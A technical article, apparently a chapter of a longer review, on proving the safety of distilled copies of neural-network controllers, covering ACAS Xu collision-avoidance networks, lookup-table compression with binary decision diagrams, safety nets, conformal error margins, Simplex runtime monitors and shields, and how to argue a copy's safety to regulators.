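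The 45 networks that researchers later adopted as a public benchmark come from an early prototype. They are the aircraft networks in the verification competition described earlier. The competition's 186 tasks for these networks come from ten single-step properties. According to Ladner and colleagues, four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each. A typical property is that the system commands a turn when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. None of the ten establishes that the turn prevents a collision, because that is a closed-loop property.

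Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whole encounters. They made assumptions that favour the system: the sensors are perfect, the ownship follows every advisory exactly and at once, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. They worked backward from the collision:

1. Divide all possible near mid-air collisions into small groups according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, the previous advisory, and whether the aircraft are at the same altitude throughout. The coarsest division has 1,267,200 groups.
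2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Round these earlier states to a grid and run the networks on them. Keep only the states in which the networks issue the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat from step 2 until no states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's range. In the second case, the search has found a complete encounter that ends in a near mid-air collision.
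5. Replay that encounter with the original networks and without rounding. If the aircraft avoid each other, use a finer grid and search again.

Because the inputs are rounded, the method only has to run the networks on a long list of inputs, so it needs no special verifier and works for networks of any design. Starting from the collision leaves far fewer cases to examine than starting from every possible encounter. Bak and Tran prove that repeated refinement must either show that the version with rounded inputs is safe or find an unsafe encounter for the original networks.

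The search usually found an unsafe encounter in less than a minute. In one, a fast intruder comes into range of a slow ownship. The networks command a turn immediately, but the aircraft still come too close. In another, the intruder approaches from behind and the ownship is already moving out of its path. The networks turn the ownship back into that path, causing a near mid-air collision that flying straight would have avoided.

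A third encounter lasts 159 seconds. A few seconds before the near mid-air collision, the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the ownship, so the input for its direction jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both numbers describe the same direction, but a network receives them as opposite ends of a range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

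They also tested how often random simulation would find such cases. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters, each as large as the first comparison of the network and the table, and drew the starting conditions evenly from the full operating range. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch contained 17.07 unsafe encounters on average, or about one in 88,000. When their altitudes were converging, the average was 0.07, or about one in 21 million, so a single batch would probably contain none.

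The simulations were also misleading about which encounters are unsafe. In every unsafe same-altitude encounter they found, the intruder was flying at more than 927 feet per second, but the backward search found a near mid-air collision with an intruder flying at only 390 feet per second. An engineer relying on the simulations might have concluded that the system would be safe if it were limited to slower intruders.

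Julian and colleagues' simulations had also included near mid-air collisions, but sensor noise or a manoeuvring intruder could have caused those. Bak and Tran's examples have neither, so the cause must be the advisories or the system's limited range.

### Proofs at restricted speeds

Because many of the unsafe encounters involved a slow ownship, Bak and Tran limited its speed to 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They proved that, in this range, the quantized version, which rounds its inputs to the grid before running the networks, avoids every near mid-air collision under their assumptions. The proof covered all intruder speeds up to 1,200 feet per second and took about 32 minutes. The claim would have been false if the ownship's speed range had extended down to 950 feet per second, because the original networks fail in one encounter at 964.1.

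The proved range is of little use for most drones, since 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles per hour. The proof also applies only if the deployed system rounds its inputs the same way. Even then, it covers separation only at one-second intervals, because Bak and Tran checked for collisions only when the system issues an advisory.

Julian and Kochenderfer had earlier obtained closed-loop proofs for HorizontalCAS, a simplified public system inspired by ACAS Xu. They divided its state space into 74.1 million cells, used a network verifier to find every possible advisory in each cell, and calculated which cells the aircraft could reach next. After enough steps, the set of reachable cells stopped changing and contained no near mid-air collisions, so the proof holds for any length of time. Finding the possible advisories took 227 hours of processor time.

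This proof fixed the ownship's speed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185. It guaranteed a separation of 1,046 feet when both aircraft followed the assumed turn rates exactly, but failed when the researchers allowed slight deviations or gave the aircraft equal speeds. The networks may still be safe under those conditions, because the method overestimates where the aircraft can go.

To tolerate deviations, Julian and Kochenderfer reduced the penalty for alerts in the teacher's objective, recalculated the table and trained new networks on it. The new networks alert more often, but the proof now allows deviations of 0.2 degrees per second. As with the stable pole controller, changing the teacher's objective produced a copy that was easier to prove safe.

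VerticalCAS, the simplified system for climbing and descending, needed a different repair. The researchers proved it safe against an intruder in level flight when the pilot responds immediately. With a delay of up to three seconds, the advisories could keep reversing. If the intruder was just above, the system advised the pilot to descend, but the pilot might still be following an earlier advisory to climb. Once the ownship had passed above the intruder, the system advised a climb, which the pilot might again follow too late. The proof succeeded after a rule against a second reversal was added. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) notes that researchers have both proved and disproved the correctness of a network version of a vertical system in special cases.

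### Whether the table has the same faults

Bak and Tran do not report testing the table on the encounters where the networks led to near mid-air collisions. The table might avoid all, some or none of these collisions, so their results show that the copy is unsafe but not whether copying made it unsafe. In the toy Pong experiment, by contrast, the researchers ran the teacher from the start where the tree lost, and the teacher did not lose.

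The encounters only hint at whether copying caused the faults. The fault at 180 degrees looks like a product of copying, because dynamic programming should assign the same scores to two descriptions of the same situation. For the encounter with the slow ownship, Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range would help, and the copy's range comes from its training data. But even at the least favourable speeds, the aircraft had more than 46 seconds before they met. The ownship could fly over 4,600 feet in that time, so better advisories should have prevented the near mid-air collision, but it is unknown whether the table gives better ones.

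Score tables can contain faults of their own. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) checked a development version of the table for ACAS Xa, which gives vertical advisories to crewed aircraft. They first proved which advisories are safe in which situations, assuming that both aircraft fly straight except for the advised climb or descent. They then compared the results with the table at all 649 billion grid points. At about 2.4 per cent of the points, the table's advisory was not provably safe although a better one was available.

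In one of these cases, the ownship was climbing and would have passed the intruder safely. The table's advisory was "do not climb", and following it led to a near mid-air collision about 20 seconds later. Jeannin and colleagues traced the fault mainly to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing, which the developers then began to improve.

The 2.4 per cent figure overstates the danger, because the calculation assumes that the pilot follows one advisory forever, while the real system can correct itself a second later. The figure also comes from a different table, with different advisories, so it doesn't show whether the ACAS Xu table would fail in Bak and Tran's encounters. To find out, someone with access to the ACAS Xu table would have to replay the encounters with it in control. This would take little computation and show whether to repair the copy or the original.

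### Agreement when the table's advisory is a turn

Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the 45 public networks, one for each possible previous advisory, with newer ACAS Xu tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of states where the table's advisory was "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 per cent of states where it was a turn.

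A single overall figure could hide this difference. If 90 per cent of states needed no action and the networks matched the table in 97 per cent of those, they would agree with it in 93 per cent of all states even if they matched only 60 per cent of the turns. Turns are harder to copy because they lie in smaller regions with complicated boundaries, while the regions that need no action are large and uniform.

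The new figures for turns are far below the 90 to 94 per cent from 2018. Both studies count how often the copy chooses the same advisory when the table's advisory is a turn, so the counting method doesn't explain the gap, but the networks and tables differ. The 2018 figure is for the single large network, compared with the table it was trained on. Boniol and colleagues tested small networks, which Julian and Kochenderfer say were trained on an early version of the table.

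The 2026 tables, for which Boniol and colleagues cite a 2020 industry standard, contain about 450 million states (about 90 million for each of the five previous advisories), compared with 120 million in the 2018 table. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect changes the developers made to the table after the networks were trained. The comparison does not separate these changes from copying errors, so it can't show how accurately the networks reproduced the table they were trained on.

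It does show that these networks would be poor substitutes for the newer tables, whatever the cause. But the figures do not measure danger, because a weak left turn in place of a strong one counts the same as a turn in the opposite direction.

### Binary decision diagrams

Boniol and colleagues propose replacing the networks with a copy that makes no errors on the table's grid. They number the possible values of each input and write the numbers in binary. For a given previous advisory, 30 bits identify a state in the table. A *binary decision diagram* tests these bits one at a time, like a decision tree, but stores identical branches only once.

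For example, a rule might answer yes if x and y are both 1, or if y and z are both 1. A complete tree that tests all three bits contains seven tests, but a diagram that starts with y contains only three. If y is 0, the answer is no. If y is 1, the diagram tests x, and then tests z if x is 0.

The order of the tests strongly affects the diagram's size. For one of the five tables, automatic reordering reduced the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638. The researchers also numbered the values so that neighbouring ones differ in only one bit, which makes similar states more likely to share branches.

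Each table takes 944 megabytes and each compiled diagram between 1.8 and 2.8, so all five diagrams together take about 12 megabytes. Much of the saving comes from leaving out the scores. A plain list of the best advisories, at three bits each, would take about 34 megabytes per table, and the diagram is 12 to 19 times smaller than that. This extra compression matters because the plain lists for all five tables would exceed Julian and colleagues' target of 120 megabytes.

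The researchers compared the program with every table entry and found no differences. On one small embedded computer, the program took 7 microseconds on average, compared with 514 for the networks, although both are fast enough for one advisory per second.

Diagrams also make single-step properties easy to check. An engineer builds one diagram for the states that the property covers and another for the forbidden advisories, then combines them with the diagram of the policy. If no state satisfies all three, the property holds for the whole table. Boniol and colleagues used this method to prove that the advisory is always "clear of conflict" when a slower intruder is at least 8,500 feet directly behind on nearly the same heading. This property doesn't cover the tail chase that Bak and Tran found, because the intruder in that case was faster.

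Four of the ten benchmark properties were false for at least one of the tables, although researchers had proved them for some of the networks. The difference between table versions may again be part of the reason. The properties also described what researchers expected sensible behaviour to be, and the table's designers never promised to satisfy them. An engineer who finds such a mismatch has to decide whether the property or the table is wrong, and can't do so from a proof about the copy.

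The diagrams' main limitation is that they contain no scores. They can match the table's advisory for a single known state, but the system can't average scores over several possible states when its sensor readings are uncertain. In the earlier example, two diagram lookups would return "clear of conflict" and "turn left", with no indication that a missed turn would be far worse than an unnecessary one. The system also can't combine threats from several intruders or adjust scores during flight. Boniol and colleagues estimate that including the scores would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger.

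### Safety nets

Another repair keeps the networks and stores corrections for their mistakes. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* proposed this design in 2021. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) published the first open version, for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. Before deployment, they run the networks on every state in the table. Wherever the networks' best advisory differs from the table's, they store the table's advisory in what they call the *safety net*.

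In flight, the system rounds the current state to the nearest grid point and looks it up in the safety net. If the point is there, the system issues the stored advisory; otherwise, it runs the network. The combined system therefore matches the table at every grid point, however poor the network is, although a worse network requires a larger safety net.

Christensen and colleagues tried networks of different shapes and sizes to keep the total small. They chose networks with three hidden layers for HorizontalCAS and five for VerticalCAS, with 100 units per layer.

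| System | States the networks get right | Networks | Safety net | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HorizontalCAS | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB |
| VerticalCAS | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The VerticalCAS networks are wrong in about 2 per cent of the 36 million states in the tables, so the safety net has to store roughly 800,000 exceptions. The whole system exceeds the 120 megabytes suggested for older aircraft computers, although it would fit on a newer one with 512 megabytes. Much of the space is due to an inefficient storage format that uses about 280 bytes per exception. Christensen and colleagues estimate that using 17 bytes per exception would reduce the system to about 20 MiB.

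Both systems are much simpler than the ones for real aircraft. HorizontalCAS, for instance, fixes the speeds of both aircraft. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a table covering the full operating range of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states for each network, compared with 53,792 in HorizontalCAS. For the ACAS Xu tables, Boniol and colleagues cite about 65 megabytes for the networks and safety net together, with one input held fixed, which is over 20 times the size of one of their diagrams.

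The 2026 version of the safety net doesn't keep the scores, though a safety net could. Christensen and colleagues trained the networks to identify only the best advisory, because this left far fewer exceptions to store than training them to reproduce all the scores. Their system therefore can't average scores over uncertain states either. A network trained on the scores could, but the safety net would guarantee only its best advisory at each grid point, and errors in the other scores could still lead to a wrong choice under uncertainty.

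The 2021 design gives a stronger guarantee between grid points than the 2026 version. It divides the state space into boxes and uses a verifier to prove that, throughout a box, the network gives only advisories that the table allows there. Boxes without a proof go into the safety net. The researchers applied this method to 304,000 boxes, with both speeds fixed and no time left before loss of vertical separation. The 2026 version covers all the time values but relies on rounding between grid points.

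Binary decision diagrams and safety nets both reproduce the table's mistakes along with its good advice, so a closed-loop proof is still necessary. Because each copy agrees exactly with the table, a proof about the advisories on the grid applies to both, provided that they round their inputs the same way and use only the best advisory, with no scores or adjustments.

Both repairs also require someone to list the teacher's answer in every state. For a network with continuous inputs, the engineer would first have to round the inputs to a grid, as Bak and Tran did. With five inputs and 40 values for each, the grid has about 100 million points, similar in size to the tables here. With ten inputs, it has about 10¹⁶ points, far too many to list.

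## Keeping the original in use: error bounds and verified monitors

A proof about a copy can be useful even if the copy never takes control. Engineers can keep the original running and add a margin to the proof to cover the difference between the two models. Or they can let the original act only while a verified controller can still keep the system safe.

Engineers may keep the original network because it performs better. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) extracted short programs from networks for 15 control tasks and proved every program safe. On all 15 tasks, the program alone took longer to bring the system to a steady state than the network did with the program as its backup. A simulated car needed 514 steps under the program and 146 under the network. But the program's proof does not cover the network, so an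 engineer who keeps the network still needs a margin or a monitor.

### Adding a margin to the copy's proof

Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, studied networks that control a system from camera images. Closed-loop verifiers cannot handle these networks directly. An image of 64 × 64 pixels supplies 4,096 inputs, and nobody has practical equations for how each pixel changes as the system moves. The copies are much smaller networks, with two layers of 20 units, and they receive physical measurements such as angle and velocity instead of an image. The procedure has five steps:

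1. Train a copy to match the original's actions, while keeping its output from changing steeply between similar states. Gradual changes make the next step more precise.
2. Use a verifier to compute a set that contains every state the copy can reach at each time step.
3. Run both controllers from the same random starts, and record the largest distance between the two runs at any step.
4. Calculate a bound on this distance from the samples.
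5. Widen the copy's reachable sets by the bound, and check that the widened set at the final step lies inside the goal.

Suppose the copy can reach only tilts between −2 and 3 degrees, and the error bound is half a degree. The engineer checks the range from −2.5 to 3.5 degrees. If the check fails but the original succeeds in simulation, the engineer can divide the starting states into smaller regions and train a separate copy for each.

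Geng and colleagues also tried bounding the difference between the two controllers' actions. In this version, the verifier widens the range of possible actions at every step, so the extra uncertainty can build up over the run.

### Calculating the bound from samples

An absolute guarantee would require the largest difference over all possible starts, which is impractical to find for a controller that works from images. *Conformal prediction* gives a bound from samples instead. For 95 per cent confidence, an engineer can run both controllers from 99 random starts and take the 95th smallest difference as the bound.

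To see why this works, consider the difference for one new start, drawn in the same way. Among all 100 differences, the new one is equally likely to have any rank, so it has a 95 per cent chance of being among the lowest 95. In that case, it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the other 99. For K samples and a permitted failure probability δ, the rule takes the difference with rank

r = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

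where the brackets mean rounding up. Geng and colleagues used 60 samples per region, for which the rule takes the 58th smallest. With fewer than 19 samples, the rank exceeds the number of samples, and the rule gives no finite bound at 95 per cent confidence.

The argument requires no assumptions about how either controller works or how the differences are distributed. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) add in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* that the bound is not overly cautious. If the differences vary continuously, it holds with probability at most 1 − δ + 1/(K + 1), or 96 per cent for 99 samples.

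The 95 per cent is an average over all the sets of samples the engineer might have drawn. A set with too few difficult starts gives a bound that is too small. With 99 samples, the bound has about a one in 40 chance of covering fewer than 90 per cent of new starts.

### What the margin guarantees

The guarantee allows a 5 per cent chance of failure for a new start drawn from the same distribution as the samples, so it does not cover every start in the region. Suppose the original fails badly from 3 per cent of starts, while the copy succeeds from all of them. About four times in five, a sample of 99 will contain four or fewer of these bad starts. The 95th smallest difference will then come from a start where the original does not fail badly, and the region may pass.

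Geng and colleagues state a stronger theorem, that with 95 per cent probability the widened sets contain every possible run of the original. Their proof supports this only for a newly sampled run. The percentage also no longer applies if runs in real use start mostly in a difficult part of the region, or if the camera produces images that differ from those in the samples.

### Results on three tasks

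Geng and colleagues tested the method on an inverted pendulum (runs of 30 steps), the underpowered car in a valley (60 steps), and the pole on a cart (20 steps). They divided the starting states into small cells and counted a cell as safe if the original succeeded in all ten simulated runs from it. The table gives the share of these safe cells that each method verified. The middle column is for a method that used the same amount of sampled data but no copy.

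| Task | Number of copies | Samples alone | Copies with a margin on distance | Copies with a margin on actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 4 | 65.6% | 79.4% | 40.5% |
| Underpowered car | 10 | 46.9% | 72.1% | 26.6% |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 67.0% | 74.5% | 72.4% |

With the margin on distance, at least 97.9 per cent of the cells that passed were safe, above the 95 per cent the researchers asked for. They also verified more cells with the copies than with the samples alone. But for the pendulum, a single copy verified only 46.6 per cent of the safe cells, fewer than the method without a copy.

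The method was sensitive to noise in the images. When the researchers perturbed the state from which they generated each image, the share verified for the car fell to as little as 42 per cent. The method also needs a test site where extra sensors or people can supply the true state for each training image.

Engineers can obtain a similar guarantee without a copy. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) train a network and then test it in random scenarios that start within a stated region and include random disturbances. If a scenario causes a failure, they add it to the training set and train again. If none does, they can state with a chosen confidence that the probability of failure is below a chosen limit. For 95 per cent confidence and a limit of 5 per cent, 59 successes in a row are enough, because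 a controller with a failure probability above 5 per cent would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing all 59 tests.

Using this statistical method, Curcio and colleagues verified regions larger than those certified mathematically with control theory, 6 times as large for the pole on a cart and 224 times as large for a quadrotor drone. The mathematical certificates cover every starting point in the region if their modelling assumptions hold, whereas the statistical ones allow rare failures. If a statistical guarantee is acceptable, a copy is worth training only when it lets the engineer verify more from the same number of runs, as it did for Geng and colleagues.

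### Letting a verified controller take over

A runtime safeguard can work without predicting what the original will do. The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered the *Simplex architecture*, which combines a capable but unverified controller, a simple verified one, and a monitor that switches control between them.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system for a real pendulum mounted on a rotating arm. A neural network normally keeps the pole upright, and the backup is a linear formula. The researchers first estimated a region of states from which the backup can steady the pole. The region has the form

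xᵀPx < 1,

where x is the state and P is a matrix that they calculated from the equations of motion. The left-hand side is 0 when the pole is upright and at rest, and reaches 1 at the edge of the region. At that point the monitor hands control to the backup, and it returns control to the network once the value has fallen below 0.1. Using two thresholds prevents rapid switching back and forth. In one test, the researchers pushed the pole hard and the network drove it toward instability, but the backup took over and recovered. Calculating xᵀPx took less than half a microsecond in a control cycle of 4 milliseconds.

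This monitor checks only the current state, so a single bad action could move the pole out of the recoverable region before the backup takes over. Guaranteeing that this can't happen requires predicting the next state before each action. Nesti and colleagues left out this prediction because computing time was limited and their estimate of the region was already cautious. The problem never occurred in their tests.

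The backup can be far less capable than the original. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that Simplex requires only that the backup can maintain or restore safety, not that the two controllers do the same job. In Nesti and colleagues' second system, a wheeled robot, the backup limits the speed near obstacles and stops the robot if it gets too close. Neither system's backup is a copy of the network, so an engineer who only needs a fallback may not need distillation.

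Imitation can still make a fallback easier to find. In one pendulum task with a strict limit on the control force, Zhu and colleagues failed in many attempts to train a safe linear formula directly. They quickly found one when they used the network as a guide.

### An extracted program as the fallback

*Shielding* checks each action before the system carries it out and replaces any that might be unsafe. Zhu and colleagues built their shields from programs that imitate the network. For one pendulum, the program applies a force of −12.05η − 5.87ω, where η is the angle and ω is the angular velocity. The training score rewards similarity to the network and heavily penalises unsafe states.

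To prove a program safe, Zhu and colleagues search for a polynomial E with three properties:

- E(s) > 0 in every unsafe state s.
- E(s) ≤ 0 in every permitted start.
- E(s′) ≤ E(s) whenever the program takes the system from state s to state s′.

The states with E(s) ≤ 0 then form a region that contains every permitted start and no unsafe state, and the program never leaves it. If the search succeeds for only some of the starts, the method finds another formula and polynomial for the rest and joins the formulas with "if" statements. The programs for the 15 tasks each needed one to four formulas.

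In operation, the shield follows a short rule at every step:

```
predict the next state s′ under the network's action
if E(s′) ≤ 0: use the network's action
otherwise:    use the program's action
```

The system starts inside the safe region. At each step, the shield uses the network's action only if it has checked that the action keeps the system there. Otherwise it uses the program's action, which has been proved to do so. If the predictions are correct, the system therefore stays in the region however badly the network behaves.

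Zhu and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps for each task. The table shows six of the 15 tasks.

| Task | Failures of the network alone | Interventions by the shield | Extra running time | Steps to settle, shielded network | Steps to settle, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre cooling | 0 | 0 | 4.7% | 14.6 | 40.1 |
| Quadcopter | 182 | 185 | 6.4% | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 9.7% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
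| Pole on a cart | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 4.7% | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Oscillator | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

The shields prevented every failure. On seven of the 15 tasks, the network never failed and the shield never intervened, so the shield's only effect was to add 2 to 9 per cent to the running time. For the pole on a cart, the program acted in fewer than one step in 2,500, and the system settled almost three times as fast as under the program alone.

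The oscillator was much harder. The network often moved back and forth across the safety limit, and the program intervened in almost 2 per cent of steps. About a quarter of these interventions were unnecessary. A more complicated polynomial can describe a larger safe region and so reduce interventions, but it takes longer to evaluate. For the self-driving car, raising the polynomial's degree from 4 to 8 reduced interventions by only 4 per cent and increased the extra running time from 7 to 27 per cent.

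These systems are small, with at most 18 state variables, and none uses images. Marzari and colleagues report that researchers have demonstrated shields that combine learned policies with symbolic rules, but mainly in small, discrete environments. When the certificate is a neural network instead of a polynomial, that network must be verified too. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) proposes doing this while the system runs.

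### Monitors that intervene too often

A cautious monitor can waste much of the performance that the original was kept for. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-driving car whose safety layer finds obstacles with a laser scanner and a geometric method that engineers can verify. In an earlier design, the layer stopped the car completely when the driving network missed an obstacle. It treated the whole field of view as critical, so a missed obstacle in another lane could stop the car.

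Bansal and colleagues change the safety layer so that, before overriding a plan, it sends its constraints to the network and accepts a new plan if that plan passes the check. The layer also uses the network's estimate of the lane boundaries to respond less strongly to obstacles outside the car's lane.

The lane estimate makes the safety layer depend on part of the system it supervises. If the network misses an obstacle and also misplaces the lane, the safety layer may ignore the obstacle too. Suppose each fault has a 50 per cent chance of spreading to any component that uses the faulty output. When both faults occur, the probability of failure under Bansal and colleagues' formulas is 50 per cent with the earlier safety layer, 62.5 per cent with the new one, and 75 per cent with none. Bansal and colleagues argue that the guarantee is unchanged because neither design promises safety when the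 lane estimate is wrong. They are right, but an engineer still has to weigh the additional risk against the unnecessary braking.

When several machines each have their own monitor, safety also depends on how they interact. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes this problem as substantially harder than supervising one controller.

### Comparison with deploying the copy

| | Copy deployed | Original with a sampled margin | Original with a monitor and fallback |
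|---|---|---|---|
| What engineers must show | The copy meets the specification | The copy meets it with room to spare, and the margin holds for most new starts | The fallback keeps the system in a safe region, and the monitor hands over in time |
| What runs | The copy | The original | The original, the monitor and, when needed, the fallback |
| Performance | The copy's | The original's | Close to the original's if interventions are rare |
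| Outside the operating domain | The copy continues without a guarantee | The original continues without a guarantee | The monitor may detect the departure, but the fallback's guarantee no longer applies |

A monitor can detect that the system is leaving the safe region but may miss a change in the environment. When Zhu and colleagues made a pendulum 0.3 kilograms heavier, a network trained on the lighter one failed 77 times in 1,000 runs. A new shield prevented all the failures and took under ten minutes to build, compared with at least 25 minutes to train a network of that size. But the researchers knew the new mass. A shield that still used the old one would predict the wrong next states, and the proof for its fallback would still assume the lighter pendulum.

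The monitor and fallback also need reliable sensors and computing time. Nesti and colleagues ran the monitor and fallback in a separate virtual machine, so that a fault or attack on the network could not disable them. When they doubled the robot's speed commands to simulate an attack, the backup still limited the robot's speed near walls. Using two virtual machines made the system more complicated to build, because they had to share processors and sensor connections. The safety nets in the aviation case are simpler, but they only restore the table's advisory, even if that advisory is unsafe.

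A monitor also needs a rule for what counts as unsafe, which is hard to write for many uses of AI. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) applies monitoring to AI agents that change cloud computing settings. A gate blocks any change that has not gone through the required approval process. Whether an approved change is sensible remains a matter of probability, because no equation defines a mistaken change the way an angle defines a fallen pole.

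## How to argue about the model that is deployed

An engineer who deploys a copy has to convince other people, such as customers or a regulator, that it is safe. A proof about the copy is only part of that argument. For the five-node tree that balances a pole, a complete argument needs five premises:

1. If the pole and cart stay within the limits in the specification, nobody gets hurt and nothing breaks.
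2. The environment model covers every cart, pole and disturbance in the *operating domain*, the range of conditions for which the engineer seeks approval.
3. The proof applies to the program that runs on the cart, with its real sensors, number formats and compiled code.
4. If conditions leave the operating domain, the system detects this in time and responds safely.
5. The tree balances the pole well enough in runs in which the tree itself chooses the actions.

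The specification, the environment model and the proof together rule out harm inside the operating domain. Detection deals with conditions outside it, and the performance figure shows that the tree is worth using. None of these premises is about the teacher.

### Evidence for each premise

*Validation* means checking a specification against the real need. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in its 2024 guidance on machine learning, sums up validation as "Did we build the right item?" and verification as "Did we build the item right?" The pole's specification in the first section limits only the tilt, so a tree could meet it and still drive the cart off the track. Engineers can look for such gaps by listing known accidents and near misses and checking that each one violates the specification.

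Marzari and colleagues note that closed-loop verification needs equations of motion that are either known or conservatively approximated. Engineers can test these equations against recordings from real equipment by checking that they allow each recorded state, given the state and action before it. A single exception that sensor noise can't explain shows that the equations are wrong.

The model must also cover the full range of conditions. Christensen and colleagues used a version of HorizontalCAS, the simplified collision-avoidance system, that fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second. The standard for the real ACAS Xu covers speeds up to 600 knots, or about 1,013 feet per second. HorizontalCAS also covers distances only up to 56,000 feet, while the standard requires tracking head-on traffic from about 85,000 feet. A proof about HorizontalCAS therefore does not cover most of the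 real operating domain.

The check against recordings can also run during operation. If the cart moves in a way that the environment model does not allow, the proof no longer applies. The check could reveal a pole that is heavier than expected, even while the angle and speed are in their normal ranges. The alarm comes after the unexpected movement, so the system must be able to recover from the state it has reached. A wheeled robot may be able to stop, but an aircraft needs a pilot or another controller to take over. EASA (2026) advises aviation authorities to ask applicants how they will detect and manage degraded performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment.

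In its guidance, EASA asks applicants to evaluate the finished model's performance on a test set and explain any difference from the results after training. If the model is a controller, the engineer also needs complete runs in which the copy is in control.

### How much of the teacher's test record carries over

Suppose the teacher network kept the pole up in all 10,000 test runs. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)^10,000. This is below 5 per cent for any p above 0.03 per cent, so at 95 per cent confidence the network fails in at most 0.03 per cent of runs.

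Now imagine that the network and the tree each start from the same state and meet the same random disturbances. As long as they choose the same actions, their runs are identical. The tree can therefore fail only if the network also fails or if the two disagree at least once:

copy's failure rate ≤ teacher's failure rate + chance of any disagreement during a run.

The engineer doesn't have to test the two controllers under the same disturbances for this to hold. Only the derivation uses shared randomness, and sharing it doesn't change either controller's failure rate.

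If the tree agrees with the network in 99.9 per cent of the states in the network's runs, the chance of any disagreement over 200 steps is at most 20 per cent, as in the behaviour-cloning example. The tree's failure rate is then at most 20.03 per cent. Even a million clean runs of the network would lower this bound by less than 0.03 percentage points. The tree may be far safer than the bound suggests, but the network's record provides almost no evidence of that.

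For the bound to fall to 0.1 per cent, the chance of any disagreement in a run would have to be at most 0.07 per cent, or an average of 3.5 disagreements per million steps. Testing would need about 4,300 runs without a disagreement to show this. If the tree controlled the same number of runs without a failure, that would show directly that it fails in at most 0.07 per cent of runs. This bound is tighter than 0.1 per cent and doesn't depend on the network's record.

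The old runs are more useful if the engineer saved every state, because they can then compare the tree's action in each one with the original model's. A clean run in which the tree matches the original throughout also counts as a clean run for the tree. If disagreements are independent and occur in 0.1 per cent of states, about 8,200 of the 10,000 runs match throughout. For the other 1,800, the engineer restarts the simulator at the first disagreement and runs the tree from there to the end. This gives the tree a record of 10,000 runs for less than a fifth of the simulation time. The method is valid only if nobody used these runs to train the tree or to choose it from several candidates, because its agreement on them would then be unusually high.

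### What else the engineer can reuse

A teacher's safety record in service has the same limits as its test record, and often nobody has saved the states that would allow a replay. Other material from the teacher remains useful because it doesn't depend on the copy behaving the same way:

- The teacher's recorded states and actions can serve as training data.
- Recordings of the equipment can test the environment model, at least in the states the teacher visited.
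- Starts from which the teacher failed, or nearly failed, are good tests for the copy. Passing them is not enough, because a copy can have faults of its own, as the toy Pong tree did.
- The teacher's behaviour can suggest a specification. If the network never lets the pole tilt more than 3 degrees, the engineer might try to prove a limit of 5 degrees for the tree. If a good teacher violates a proposed property, the property itself may be wrong.

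EASA treats changes to an approved model similarly. When developers move a model to a new processor, they can reuse the evidence about data and training but must meet the implementation objectives again. When they retrain it with a newer version of the training software, they can reuse most of the evidence about data but must meet all the training objectives again. EASA does not list distillation among these changes. A copy differs from its teacher at least as much as a retrained model differs from its predecessor, so the engineer should not expect to reuse more than the evidence about data.

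EASA warns that improving a model after seeing its test results may invalidate the test set. An engineer who has compared many candidate trees on the teacher's test set needs a new test set for the final measurement.

### Connecting the two models

Engineers can justify a claim about the copy in three ways, which differ in how much evidence they take from the teacher.

| Method | When it is available | What carries over from the teacher |
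|---|---|---|
| Exact equivalence | A computer can check every input, or compare the two models exactly in some other way | All evidence about outputs, including known faults |
| Bounded difference | The outputs are numbers, and the teacher meets the requirement with room to spare | Requirements with enough room to absorb the difference |
| Fresh proof | The copy is small enough to verify, and the engineer has a specification and any environment model it needs | Nothing |

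Exact equivalence is realistic for lookup tables and small discrete worlds. Boniol and colleagues built binary decision diagrams for ACAS Xu. Once the order of the tests is fixed, each function has only one possible diagram, so two policies are equivalent exactly when their diagrams are identical. They also proved that in every state on the grid, exactly one of the five advisories applies. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* lists compression that leaves a model's behaviour unchanged as a problem that exact solvers can address.

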